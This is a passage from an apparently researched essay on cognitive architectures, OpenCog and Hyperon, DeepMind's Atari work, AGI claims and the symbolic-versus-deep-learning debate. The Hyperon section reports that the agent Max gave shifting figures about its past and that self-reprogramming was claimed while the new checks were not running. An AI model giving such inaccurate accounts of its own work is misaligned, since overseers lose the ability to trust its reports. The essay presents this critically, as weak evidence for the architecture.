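In their example, a robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator and closes the door after every item. An instructor tells it to do better. The robot recalls the episode, notices that it keeps closing a door it is about to open again, imagines the same moment with more food waiting, and learns not to close the door. Soar already has most of what this requires. ACT-R has no separate memory for episodes and no built-in way to mark a situation as imaginary, so a programmer has to reserve slots for the purpose. The same four researchers have another paper on the subject, *Unified, Comprehensive Metacognition within the Common Model of Cognition*, which Soar's *Publications* page lists as in press for a 2026 conference.

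Critics have questioned both the content of the standard model of the mind and the reasons for believing it. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) points out that the standard model of physics has symmetry laws that yield predictions, while a standard model of the mind has none, and that researchers do not even agree on how detailed its parts should be. A premature standard could also push promising alternatives aside. The organisers of a meeting about the model anticipated complaints about omissions. They wrote on the *2017 Symposium* web page of USC ICT, a research institute in California, that a part is usually missing because there is no consensus on it, not because it was judged unimportant.

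That reply does not answer Bello and Bringsjord's second objection. Besides alleging a "glaring omission", their *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind* challenged the use of convergence as evidence. Agreement between ACT-R, Soar and Sigma would be strong evidence if their designers had worked independently. But all three belong to the production-rule tradition that Newell helped to found, and Rosenbloom helped to build Soar before he developed Sigma. The similarity to Leabra is better evidence because Leabra came from the opposite tradition, but the similarity supports only the broad arrangement of the parts.

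The model also doesn't explain where a mind's first knowledge comes from. In the model, a mind starts with only its architecture and learns everything else, but a new ACT-R or Soar program has empty memories and can do almost nothing until somebody writes rules for it.

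## OpenCog and DeepMind: two routes to general AI

In the late 1990s Shane Legg, who later helped to found the AI company DeepMind, worked for Ben Goertzel at Webmind, a start-up in New York. Goertzel, a mathematician, had turned against rule-based AI years before, finding the idea of "manually encoding all the knowledge required for human-like cognition" absurd (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023, *OpenCog Hyperon*). Webmind was supposed to run huge numbers of small pattern-recognising programs across the internet, and Goertzel hoped that a mind would emerge from them. The technology of the time was inadequate, and the company went bankrupt in 2001. Will Douglas Heaven, who told this story in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020, presented Goertzel and Legg as representing two very different branches of AI with common roots.

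The name of the field also comes from their acquaintance. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad, human-level abilities, and thought their working title, "Real AI", too controversial. Goertzel asked friends for ideas, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he didn't love the phrase but preferred it to the alternatives. One of these, "strong AI", already had another meaning in philosophy and implied that a program such as the chess champion Deep Blue was weak. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

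### OpenCog's shared graph

Goertzel, Pennachin and others followed Webmind with the Novamente Cognition Engine, and in 2008 they released much of it as the open-source project OpenCog. Webmind's main loop had gone through its many agents one by one, while Novamente's went through a short list of mental processes, such as reasoning and learning, that all worked on one shared store of knowledge.

OpenCog stores knowledge in the AtomSpace, a graph whose nodes and links are both called Atoms. A link can join any number of nodes and can also point to another link. To store "Ann knows that Mary loves John", the system can link Ann to the link that joins Mary and John. Atoms also carry numbers, such as the probability that a statement is true.

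One process that uses these numbers is Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). PLN gives each statement a strength between 0 and 1, along with a measure of how much evidence supports it. Suppose that a volunteer feeds some of the animals at a shelter, and the AtomSpace contains these facts:

- 80% of the animals the volunteer feeds are cats (s_AB = 0.8).
- 90% of the cats sleep indoors (s_BC = 0.9).
- Half of all the animals are cats (s_B = 0.5).
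- 60% of all the animals sleep indoors (s_C = 0.6).

PLN can estimate how many of the volunteer's animals sleep indoors with its deduction formula:

*s_AC = s_AB × s_BC + (1 − s_AB) × (s_C − s_B × s_BC) / (1 − s_B)*

The cats contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the shelter has 100 animals, 60 sleep indoors, and 45 of those are cats. The other 15 come from the 50 animals that are not cats, so 30% of the non-cats sleep indoors. Non-cats make up a fifth of the volunteer's animals, so they add 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The answer is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78.

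A production rule with "cat" among its conditions would ignore the animals that are not cats. PLN's answer, however, depends on the volunteer's cats being typical of the shelter's cats, and likewise for the other animals. If the volunteer works only in the yard, 0.78 is far too high, and no one could detect the mistake from the four numbers alone.

OpenCog's second main process, evolutionary program learning, writes small programs by trial and selection. To learn when a game character should pick up an object, it might start with the rule "pick it up if it is near" and test that on recorded examples. It then tries variations, such as adding "and it is not heavy". It keeps those that score best and varies them again. People supply the examples, the scoring and the basic pieces of the programs.

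The third, attention allocation, selects which Atoms the others should work on, since no computer can reason about everything in a large graph. It represents importance as a currency. Atoms gain currency by being useful, pass some of it to Atoms they are linked to, and lose some as rent while they stay in the centre of attention. ACT-R's activation numbers serve a similar purpose for memory, but OpenCog also uses its currency to guide reasoning and learning.

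Goertzel justifies combining so many methods by what he calls cognitive synergy. When one process gets stuck, it should be able to hand the problem to another that works differently. If PLN can't derive when to pick something up, for example, program learning might find a rule from examples and put it in the AtomSpace, where PLN can reason with it. Soar also starts new work when it reaches an impasse, but it uses the same decision cycle. OpenCog's developers wrote the processes and their shared format, and the system was supposed to fill the graph with knowledge mostly by itself.

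Goertzel and colleagues credit Novamente with research papers and "some limited practical deployments", mainly in language processing and signal analysis. OpenCog then struggled because it was hard to use and did not scale well.

### A deep network for perception

To get facts from a camera into an AtomSpace, OpenCog's developers tried DeSTIN, a system that Itamar Arel, Derek Rose and Robert Coop had introduced in 2009. DeSTIN is a stack of layers. Each node in the bottom layer processes a small patch of the image, and each node above combines the outputs of several nodes below. The system learns without labels by grouping its inputs into clusters. Its designers called it deep learning because of the layers, though unlike the networks behind today's language models, it does not rely on backpropagation.

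In 2013 Goertzel, Ted Sanders and Jade O'Neill described a way to connect DeSTIN to PLN. They showed DeSTIN images of typed letters and recorded the state of its nodes. A second program searched these records for recurring combinations of node states. Statements relating the combinations to the letters then went to PLN, which could reason with them like any other uncertain facts.

This connection was more ambitious than the one in SAL because a program looked for the symbols, whereas in SAL people matched each of Leabra's visual categories to an ACT-R symbol by hand. But the 2013 paper included only simple illustrations with letters, and an ordinary deep network trained on labelled photographs had already won the 2012 image-recognition contest. DeSTIN did not become OpenCog's long-term perception system.

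Later developers used mainstream networks. *What Kind of Programming Language Best Suits Integrative AGI?* (2020) describes an expression that recognises simple cases of jaywalking from the output of deep visual recognisers. The networks might detect a person, a road and a crossing, and the symbolic part would check that the person is on the road and away from the crossing. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected OpenCog to Torch, a standard deep-learning library. The connection worked, but OpenCog was much slower than the networks, especially when they ran on graphics chips, and this limited the combined system.

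### DeepMind's bet on reward

Legg had meanwhile gone to Switzerland to study with Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence. Their 2007 definition of intelligence is close to one that Goertzel had published in 1991, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Legg and Hutter turned theirs into a formula:

*intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V*

The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. *V* is the agent's expected reward in each environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. A reward of 0.8 adds 0.8 / 8 = 0.1 to the total in a 3-bit environment, but less than 0.001 in a 10-bit one. Nobody can compute the total, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. The total depends only on the reward the agent collects across these environments, whether or not it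 uses memories, rules or a language of thought to do so.

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company's early work resembled a small, practical version of that formula, with Atari 2600 games as the environments and the score as the reward. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published results on seven games in 2013 and on 49 games in *Nature* in 2015. Legg co-wrote the 2015 paper.

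DeepMind called its system a deep Q-network. In the 2015 version, the network received the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers in all. For each possible joystick action, it estimated the future score if the player took that action now. The system usually chose the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acted at random to discover something new.

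The deep Q-network calculates the error in an estimate almost as Soar does for the numbers on its operators. Soar uses the error to change a number attached to a hand-written rule, while the deep Q-network uses backpropagation to adjust all its weights, including those that turn pixels into useful features.

Neighbouring frames look almost the same, and a network trained on them in order tends to forget what it learned earlier. Mnih and colleagues therefore kept the most recent million frames in memory and trained on random samples from them.

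In 2013 the system beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games, and a human expert on three. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues tested the network on 49 games and placed each score on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and the network 401.2, or 1,327% on this scale. The network reached at least 75% on 29 games. It also beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games, even though some of those methods used hand-made descriptions of the screen.

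Montezuma's Revenge was the clearest failure, with a score of 0%. The player has to climb down ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points, and random joystick movements almost never get that far. A person who sees a key and a locked door has a good idea of what to do. The human tester had only about two hours of practice on each game, while the network had the equivalent of 38 days.

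People designed the network's layout and wrote the learning procedure and the code that prepared the images. They also supplied the list of actions, the score and, where a game had one, the count of remaining lives. The system learned everything about how to play, using the same settings for all 49 games. The learning procedure was general, but it had to train a new network from scratch for each game, and a network trained on Breakout could not play Pong.

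Even so, this was much stronger evidence than OpenCog had produced. DeepMind hadn't designed the games, the scores were objective, and other laboratories could repeat the experiment. Goertzel was working on a harder problem, combining reasoning, language and memory in a single mind, and had far less money. That explains part of the difference in results, but evidence for synergy was still missing. DeepMind also sometimes used hand-written methods. Its Go program, AlphaGo, combined neural networks with a search procedure that people had designed.

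### Hyperon, the rewrite

Around 2020, OpenCog's developers decided to rebuild the system almost from scratch, partly because its connection to Torch was slow. The successor, OpenCog Hyperon, keeps the AtomSpace and the idea of synergy but has new underlying software and its own programming language, MeTTa.

A MeTTa program consists of Atoms and is stored in the AtomSpace with the rest of the system's knowledge. For instance, the graph might contain the general statement

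*(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))*

where *$x* is a variable. If a query asks what follows from *(Human Socrates)*, the system matches the two expressions, replaces *$x* with Socrates and returns *(Mortal Socrates)*. Since the program's rules are Atoms too, another program can search them, reason about them and rewrite them. Potapov argues that a library written in Python could not offer this, because the AI would be unable to inspect the Python code as knowledge. Special Atoms can wrap ordinary code and data from outside, which gives neural networks a way in.

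Goertzel had long advised against designing new programming languages for AGI. By his account, many researchers thought a better language would make AGI easier, and found 30 years later that they had spent their careers on programming languages. He believes Hyperon's team is in a better position because it had built several earlier systems and knew what it wanted the language to do.

In November 2025 the ASI Alliance, a group that includes Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, released Hyperon's first alpha version. Goertzel told DL News that one new component makes the AtomSpace fast and lets many processes use it at once, while another spreads it over a cluster of computers. The Alliance called the new versions "extremely fast and scalable" in its announcement but gave no measurements. It said the software was fast on sparse tasks that are mostly pattern matching, and that modules for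 denser work, the kind neural networks do, were still to come.

OmegaClaw is the part of Hyperon that people can most easily try. It is a language agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop with memory, tools and goals so that it can act over many steps. Patrick Hammer of SingularityNET wrote the first version. According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, documentation from a partner company, the control loop is about 200 lines of MeTTa. The loop is written by hand, but the trained language model reads messages and selects the next action. It can store and look up facts in the AtomSpace and send problems to hand-written logic systems, either PLN or Non-Axiomatic Logic, which Pei Wang developed for reasoning from limited evidence.

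Hyperon's reliance on language models is surprising, because in 2023 Goertzel and colleagues predicted that human-level AGI would defy "simplistic cognitive architectures (like current LLMs or anything centered on these)". In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes OmegaClaw's first agent, Max Botnick, as ordinary language models with a "thin but real" layer of Hyperon memory and reasoning. He lists what is still missing, including good control over which inferences to make, ways to invent new concepts, and trained connections between the model's internal activity and the AtomSpace.

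Goertzel's evidence that the thin layer matters is a conversation with Max. He gave Max a mathematical paper, written largely by language models, which argued that honesty usually benefits an agent that can inspect its own beliefs. Max replied that an agent can't correct contradictions it can't detect, and proposed regular checks that compare beliefs from different contexts. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem. Max then matched the theorem's terms to parts of its own code, and a few days later reported that it had built several of the proposed checks.

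The objection was a good one, but the episode is weak evidence for the architecture. According to the post's subtitle, the agent reprogrammed itself, but Max wrote that the new checks were not running in its continuous loop. Max's account of its past also changed. In one message it wrote that a colleague had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, but in a later one it credited the same colleague with two. Max used the second figure to calculate the value of 0.286 (2 divided by 7) that it fitted to the theorem. Above all, nobody gave the same paper to the same language model without Hyperon, and a strong model might well have raised the same objection.

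After the 2026 AGI conference, Goertzel set out what better evidence would look like. His plan in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* is for teams of OmegaClaw agents to help build their own successors. They would start with a working system, add one mechanism from the research papers, compare the two versions under the same conditions, and keep the mechanism only if it helped. To study three mechanisms, they would test every combination, which would separate the value of each mechanism from any synergy between them. They could also find weak points by substitution. For example, if an agent that gets lost in a maze still gets lost when given a perfect map, the fault probably lies in its planning.

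These are sensible tests, and OpenCog has needed them since 2008, but Goertzel acknowledges that the set of tasks does not exist yet. He calls the idea that the loop will speed itself up a hypothesis, and lists ways it could fail, such as mechanisms that don't work together or people having to step in too often. By late 2026, the Hyperon project has produced usable software and an agent that runs for long periods, but the claim that its symbolic parts add general intelligence to a language model is still a forecast.

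### The AGI conferences and deep learning

Goertzel, Wang and other researchers outside the mainstream built a field around the new name, AGI. A workshop in 2006 drew about 40 people, and annual conferences began in 2008 and a journal in 2009. In his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, updated February 2026), Wang says that many of them saw AGI as simply the original aim of AI, and that the "G" was added because "AI" had come to mean work on narrow problems.

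This community had kept the goal of general AI alive when few others would discuss it. Then companies using deep learning, which most of its members had not chosen, began to claim the goal for themselves. Wang complains that many people now treat "AGI" and "language model" as synonyms. He traces much of the argument to the word "general". A system might be general because it can solve the problems that people can solve, which favours language models. His own system, NARS, is meant to be general in the sense that it can try any problem it can represent and learn from the attempt. Solving a long list of problems is not enough to make a system general in this second sense. Yet Wang's list of representative AGI projects includes ChatGPT alongside ACT-R, and leaves out AlphaGo because it was not clearly aimed at AGI.

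The AGI conferences became more mixed. The AGI Conference website lists the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber among past speakers, along with Paul Rosenbloom of Soar and Sigma. The keynote speakers in 2025 included Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and a research manager from Meta. At the 2026 meeting in San Francisco, Goertzel met many people who were giving language agents piles of research papers, including his own, and telling the agents to combine everything into an AGI. He thinks combining everything at once will fail because each component needs so much adjustment before it works at full scale.

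On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra qualified, according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The community's most direct answer came a week later, when the AGI Society, which organizes the conferences, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years.

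The comparison first notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition of AGI or a test for it, and that no test is generally accepted. It then credits Astra with a wide range of results. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate a computer. It scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench but did very well on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, whose makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

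The proposed tests go well beyond such benchmarks. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and proposed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The society found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed abilities. It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. It also distinguished Astra's abilities from those of a stronger internal model at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the stronger model produced the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra only formalised and checked the proof.

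Goertzel chairs the society and is building a rival system, so the society is hardly a neutral judge. But the comparison was done carefully, and OmegaClaw would fare much worse in it, since Goertzel had no such scores for that system. Its main limitation is that untested abilities count neither for nor against Astra, so both sides can keep their opinions where evidence is missing. One of the frameworks it cites, DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Legg helped write, suggests a more useful approach, rating how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. Astra's mathematics scores are mostly evidence of performance, while a robot making coffee in a stranger's kitchen would be evidence of range.

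## The public argument over deep learning since 2012

Most of the companies that now say they are close to AGI build on deep learning, which became dominant after the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. The organizers gave each team about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories, then tested the teams' programs on new photographs. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and the result counted as an error only if all five were wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

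The Toronto network learned its own features from the pixels. The runners-up had used features that people designed, such as summaries of the edges in each patch of a picture, and their program learned only how to classify pictures from those features. The Toronto network had eight layers with about 60 million weights, and trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. People still chose its layout, including convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image so that the network doesn't have to learn separately what an ear looks like in each corner. By 2017 the winning entry's error rate was about 2%.

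The sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières put this result into a longer history in *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), which used citations in scientific papers to chart the influence of the two camps. By this measure, neural networks had more influence in the early years and symbolic AI from the 1960s until about the early 1990s, when networks regained the lead, well before ImageNet. The sociologists describe the change as a reversal of what people give the machine. In symbolic AI, people supply a program and data and the machine returns answers, whereas in deep learning they supply data and answers and it returns the program.

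Much of the attention that citations measure came from engineers who had no theory of mind to defend. The camp that won in 2012 differed somewhat from the connectionists who had argued with Pinker and Fodor. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) argue that connectionists before and after about 2010 differ in their goals, mechanisms and scientific questions.

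### The case against deep learning alone

The best-known critic of the new consensus was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had written his dissertation on children's past-tense errors. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) he listed ten limits. Deep learning, he wrote:

- needs too much data
- transfers poorly to changed conditions
- has no natural way to represent hierarchical structure
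- struggles with open-ended inference
- is opaque
- combines badly with existing knowledge
- cannot by itself tell causes from correlations
- assumes a stable world
- gives good approximations that people cannot fully trust
- is hard to engineer with.

One of his examples was Breakout, which DeepMind's Atari network played so well. Researchers at the company Vicarious had trained a similar network on the game and then moved the paddle slightly up the screen. The network then played very badly, although a person would hardly notice the change.

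Marcus wanted to keep deep learning and add symbols to it. His fullest argument is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus. It rests on the point that algebraic rules apply to variables, so someone who knows that x = y + 2 can work out x for any y, including numbers unlike any they have seen. Marcus argued that networks instead interpolate between examples and do poorly outside them. This is close to the systematicity argument of the 1980s, but with failures of real products as the evidence. A Tesla driving itself did not recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. When Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave the language model GPT-3 a story in which someone poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, it continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead."

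In the essay, Marcus also attacked the hope that bigger networks would solve such problems. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had found "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's text predictions improve at a regular rate as its size, data and computation grow. Marcus replied that predicting words is not comprehension, and that an observed trend may stop. He thought deep learning might already be near the point of diminishing returns.

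Marcus cited the 2021 NetHack Challenge as a positive example. In it, AI systems explored a dungeon that the game generates afresh each time, and a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a factor of three. Marcus credited the program's ability to recognize objects and their relations. But people who knew NetHack had written its strategies by hand, and the program could do nothing but play the game. The result is better evidence that expert knowledge helps in one game than that symbols lead to general intelligence.

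The premise about variables has also weakened. Experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Li and Webb showed that networks can learn abstract variables if their training is varied enough. Marcus was right, however, that nothing in a network guarantees that it will learn them.

In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue instead from what a mind has to do. They distinguish external intelligence, that of the programmer who solves a problem, from internal intelligence, that of the system. They say an AGI would have to learn new objects, words and skills one at a time as it goes along, form its own concepts, unlearn what turns out to be false and monitor its own thinking. Like Soar's developers, they object that language models learn almost everything in advance and may lose what they have learned when retrained. They consider it extremely unlikely that such models could become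 AGI with minor enhancements, and recommend cognitive architectures instead.

They also criticize the architectures, most of which they call too modular, too inefficient and lacking a deep theory of learning. Voss runs AIGO.ai, a company developing an alternative. The objection about continuous learning is the strongest part of their paper, because a better score on a test of existing knowledge doesn't answer it. But they make their position hard to test by writing that early AGI systems will "by definition" do very poorly on existing benchmarks, so a bad result would count neither for nor against their own approach.

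### Hinton, Cyc and the Bitter Lesson

In 1990 Hinton edited a journal issue on how networks might process symbols. By 2015, according to Marcus's essay, he was comparing symbols to the aether, the invisible substance that physicists once thought carried light. Marcus also reports that Hinton told European Union leaders that more investment in symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake", like investing in combustion engines in the era of electric cars. Marcus is an opponent of Hinton's view and complains that Hinton never gave him a detailed argument for it. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton expressed the view more mildly in a 2015 review in *Nature*, which they ended by calling for operations on large vectors to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols.

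A more substantial argument against hand-building comes from the record of people who tried it. The largest attempt is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. People supplied everything in its design, from the logic to the facts. Lenat's team set out to write down common sense in formal logic, including facts too obvious for encyclopedias to print, such as that people stop buying things after they die. Each statement belongs to a context, so the statement that vampires exist can be true in *Dracula* but false in a hospital. Inference programs draw conclusions from these statements.

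In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 it held about 24.5 million assertions, had taken well over 1,000 person-years, and was still unfinished. Cyc could show the steps behind its conclusions and had commercial uses, but outsiders had few ways to test it. Language models later learned much of the same common sense from ordinary text, without anyone listing it. Lenat came to want both approaches, and in 2023, the year he died, he and Marcus proposed using Cyc to check the output of language models and to supply them with reliable material.

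Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, turned failures of this sort into a general claim. He wrote that over 70 years of AI research the most effective methods had been general ones that make use of computation. Researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same, so they try to improve their programs by adding human knowledge. That helps for a while. Then computation becomes much cheaper, and a simpler method that can absorb more of it wins. Sutton gives four examples:

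| Field | Knowledge that people built in | What won |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Deep Blue's massive search, in 1997 |
| Go | The same, for about 20 years longer | Search, plus learning from self-play |
| Speech recognition | Words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning |
| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | Deep networks built on convolution |

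He concludes from these that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with computation. He adds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that people should therefore build in only the methods for discovering them.

Two of the four examples in Sutton's essay do not fit the common reading of it as a verdict for neural networks over symbolic AI. Deep Blue was a symbolic program with no neural network. It generated and tested chess positions, as Newell and Simon said an intelligent system should, and grandmasters helped write the formula it used to evaluate them. Success at Go required search as well as a network. The record Sutton describes is evidence against writing down what an expert knows, but it gives little reason to reject symbolic procedures that can use more computation.

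### What people still design

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered within a week in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that human ingenuity had only moved to another place. Engineers built convolution into vision networks because they knew that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture. For most machine learning problems, a person still had to design a particular network before the learning would go well. People also collected and labelled the data. Brooks wanted any comparison of the two approaches to count the human work and the electricity.

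Sutton can accept the facts and keep most of his conclusion, because convolution is one short idea that applies to every photograph, whereas Cyc needed a new statement for every fact. But Brooks was right that general methods require resources, and figures from the end of 2026 suggest how much those methods matter.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan led the work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, which is less than outsiders had assumed. That total includes later reinforcement learning, according to a company clarification that backslashN (2026)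 relayed to a discussion forum in *backslashN's Shortform*. The largest models may have taken more operations than this. Anthropic has not published which new algorithms it used or how much each contributed, as the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times pointed out in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

Progress in algorithms doesn't clearly support Brooks over the case for computation, because the two are hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help much only in large training runs. In an invented example, a new network design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25, so a researcher with a small computer would hardly notice the improvement.

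Finding algorithms takes computation too, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

*(research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45*

Under the assumed exponents, quadrupling labour alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and computing makes it four times as fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

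Sutton's lesson therefore needs correcting, at least in the popular form that more computation is all that matters. People, with growing help from AI, keep inventing better learning methods, and large computers make it possible to find and use them. None of these figures supports a return to Lenat's approach, in which people write down the knowledge itself.

### Deliberate reasoning inside networks

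Some leaders of deep learning agreed with much of Marcus's criticism. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, gave a 2019 lecture titled *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman uses "System 1" for fast, intuitive thought and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thought. Bengio said that networks were good at System 1 thought and had to learn System 2 thought, including how to reason about causes and how to combine familiar parts in new ways.

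Bengio did not want to attach a rule system to a neural network. In his earlier proposal, the "consciousness prior", a network holds a very large number of learned features, and an attention mechanism selects a few at a time. A thought such as "if I let go of this cup, it will break" involves only a handful of variables, and Bengio suggested training networks to find variables that allow short, useful statements of this kind. The network would learn which features to pass through a bottleneck that people had designed.

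When Marcus and Bengio debated in Montreal in December 2019, they wanted AI to have much the same abilities. Marcus thought that a network which picks out variables and operates on them was already manipulating symbols, and that Bengio should call it a hybrid. Bengio defined deep learning broadly enough to include such a network, and rejected only the old kind of symbols, which have no learned vectors behind them. Much of the debate was about what to call this kind of network. Their one real difference was over whether people should design the operations or the network should learn them through training.

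Reinforcement learning has since given language models a kind of System 2, though it differs somewhat from the one Bengio described. The models do much of their reasoning word by word in ordinary language, and their designers did not have to build in a special set of causal variables.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, kept more of the old idea of a cognitive architecture. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) divides a mind into six modules. Perception estimates the state of the world, and a short-term memory stores it. An actor proposes a series of actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores the prediction, with a high score meaning discomfort. The actor then changes its plan to lower the cost before acting. A configurator adjusts the other five modules to the task.

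Soar does something similar when it tries out an operator in a substate, but people write the rules for that simulation. In LeCun's design, the world model is a network that learns from observation. Because every module is differentiable, the actor can improve a plan using gradients, as backpropagation does with weights. People specify the layout of the modules and the built-in drives. The design is a cognitive architecture by the definition used for Soar and ACT-R, although it contains no production rules. It was a proposal, not a working system, and LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a hard task into easier ones.

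### Forecasts and the AAAI survey

Both camps have made predictions that can be checked, the most famous of which is Hinton's. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", saying it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. In 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, while using AI throughout the department. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Networks did become good at reading scans, but his original prediction overlooked the rest of a radiologist's job.

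Marcus's own warning of diminishing returns has held up less well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a combined index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reaches a similar conclusion about the abilities that matter for AI research.

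Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and the growth of reinforcement learning. So Marcus may have been right that enlarging GPT-3 alone would not be enough, but he was wrong about what would follow, because the main remedy was to train the same sort of network in a different way.

Other forecasts remain open. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Musk, who did not take it up, would have won if an AI could do at least three of five things: follow a film, follow a novel, cook in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The mathematical test no longer looks remote, though the kitchen test still does. Fortune (2025) quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", and LeCun as saying that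 scaling up language models would never be enough to reach human level. OpenAI's president has now said that he believes AGI is here, but there is no agreed test that would let his claim settle either forecast.

Most of LeCun's colleagues agreed with him at the time. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, published a report that included a survey of its community. Some 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. TechSpot reported that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the report's panel, criticised the "vast investments in scaling".

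Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research (AAAI, 2025), at a time when companies were building the largest models. About a fifth were students, and just over half lived in North America. The respondents were volunteers, so the result may not hold for AI researchers in general.

The survey also produced a result that gets less attention. When asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% of those who answered put it at half or more. Only slightly over 55% of the respondents answered the questions on reasoning, so this was about 160 people, or a third of the total. It is also unclear what "half" would mean, since a small calculator attached to an enormous network might be 1% of the system by size and do all of the arithmetic. The same respondents defined reasoning loosely,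 with only 23.7% saying that it required a formal system and a solver.

The panel worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were just appearing. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a formal proof checker. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that at least half of human-level reasoning has to be symbolic, unless the steps inside the network also count as symbolic.

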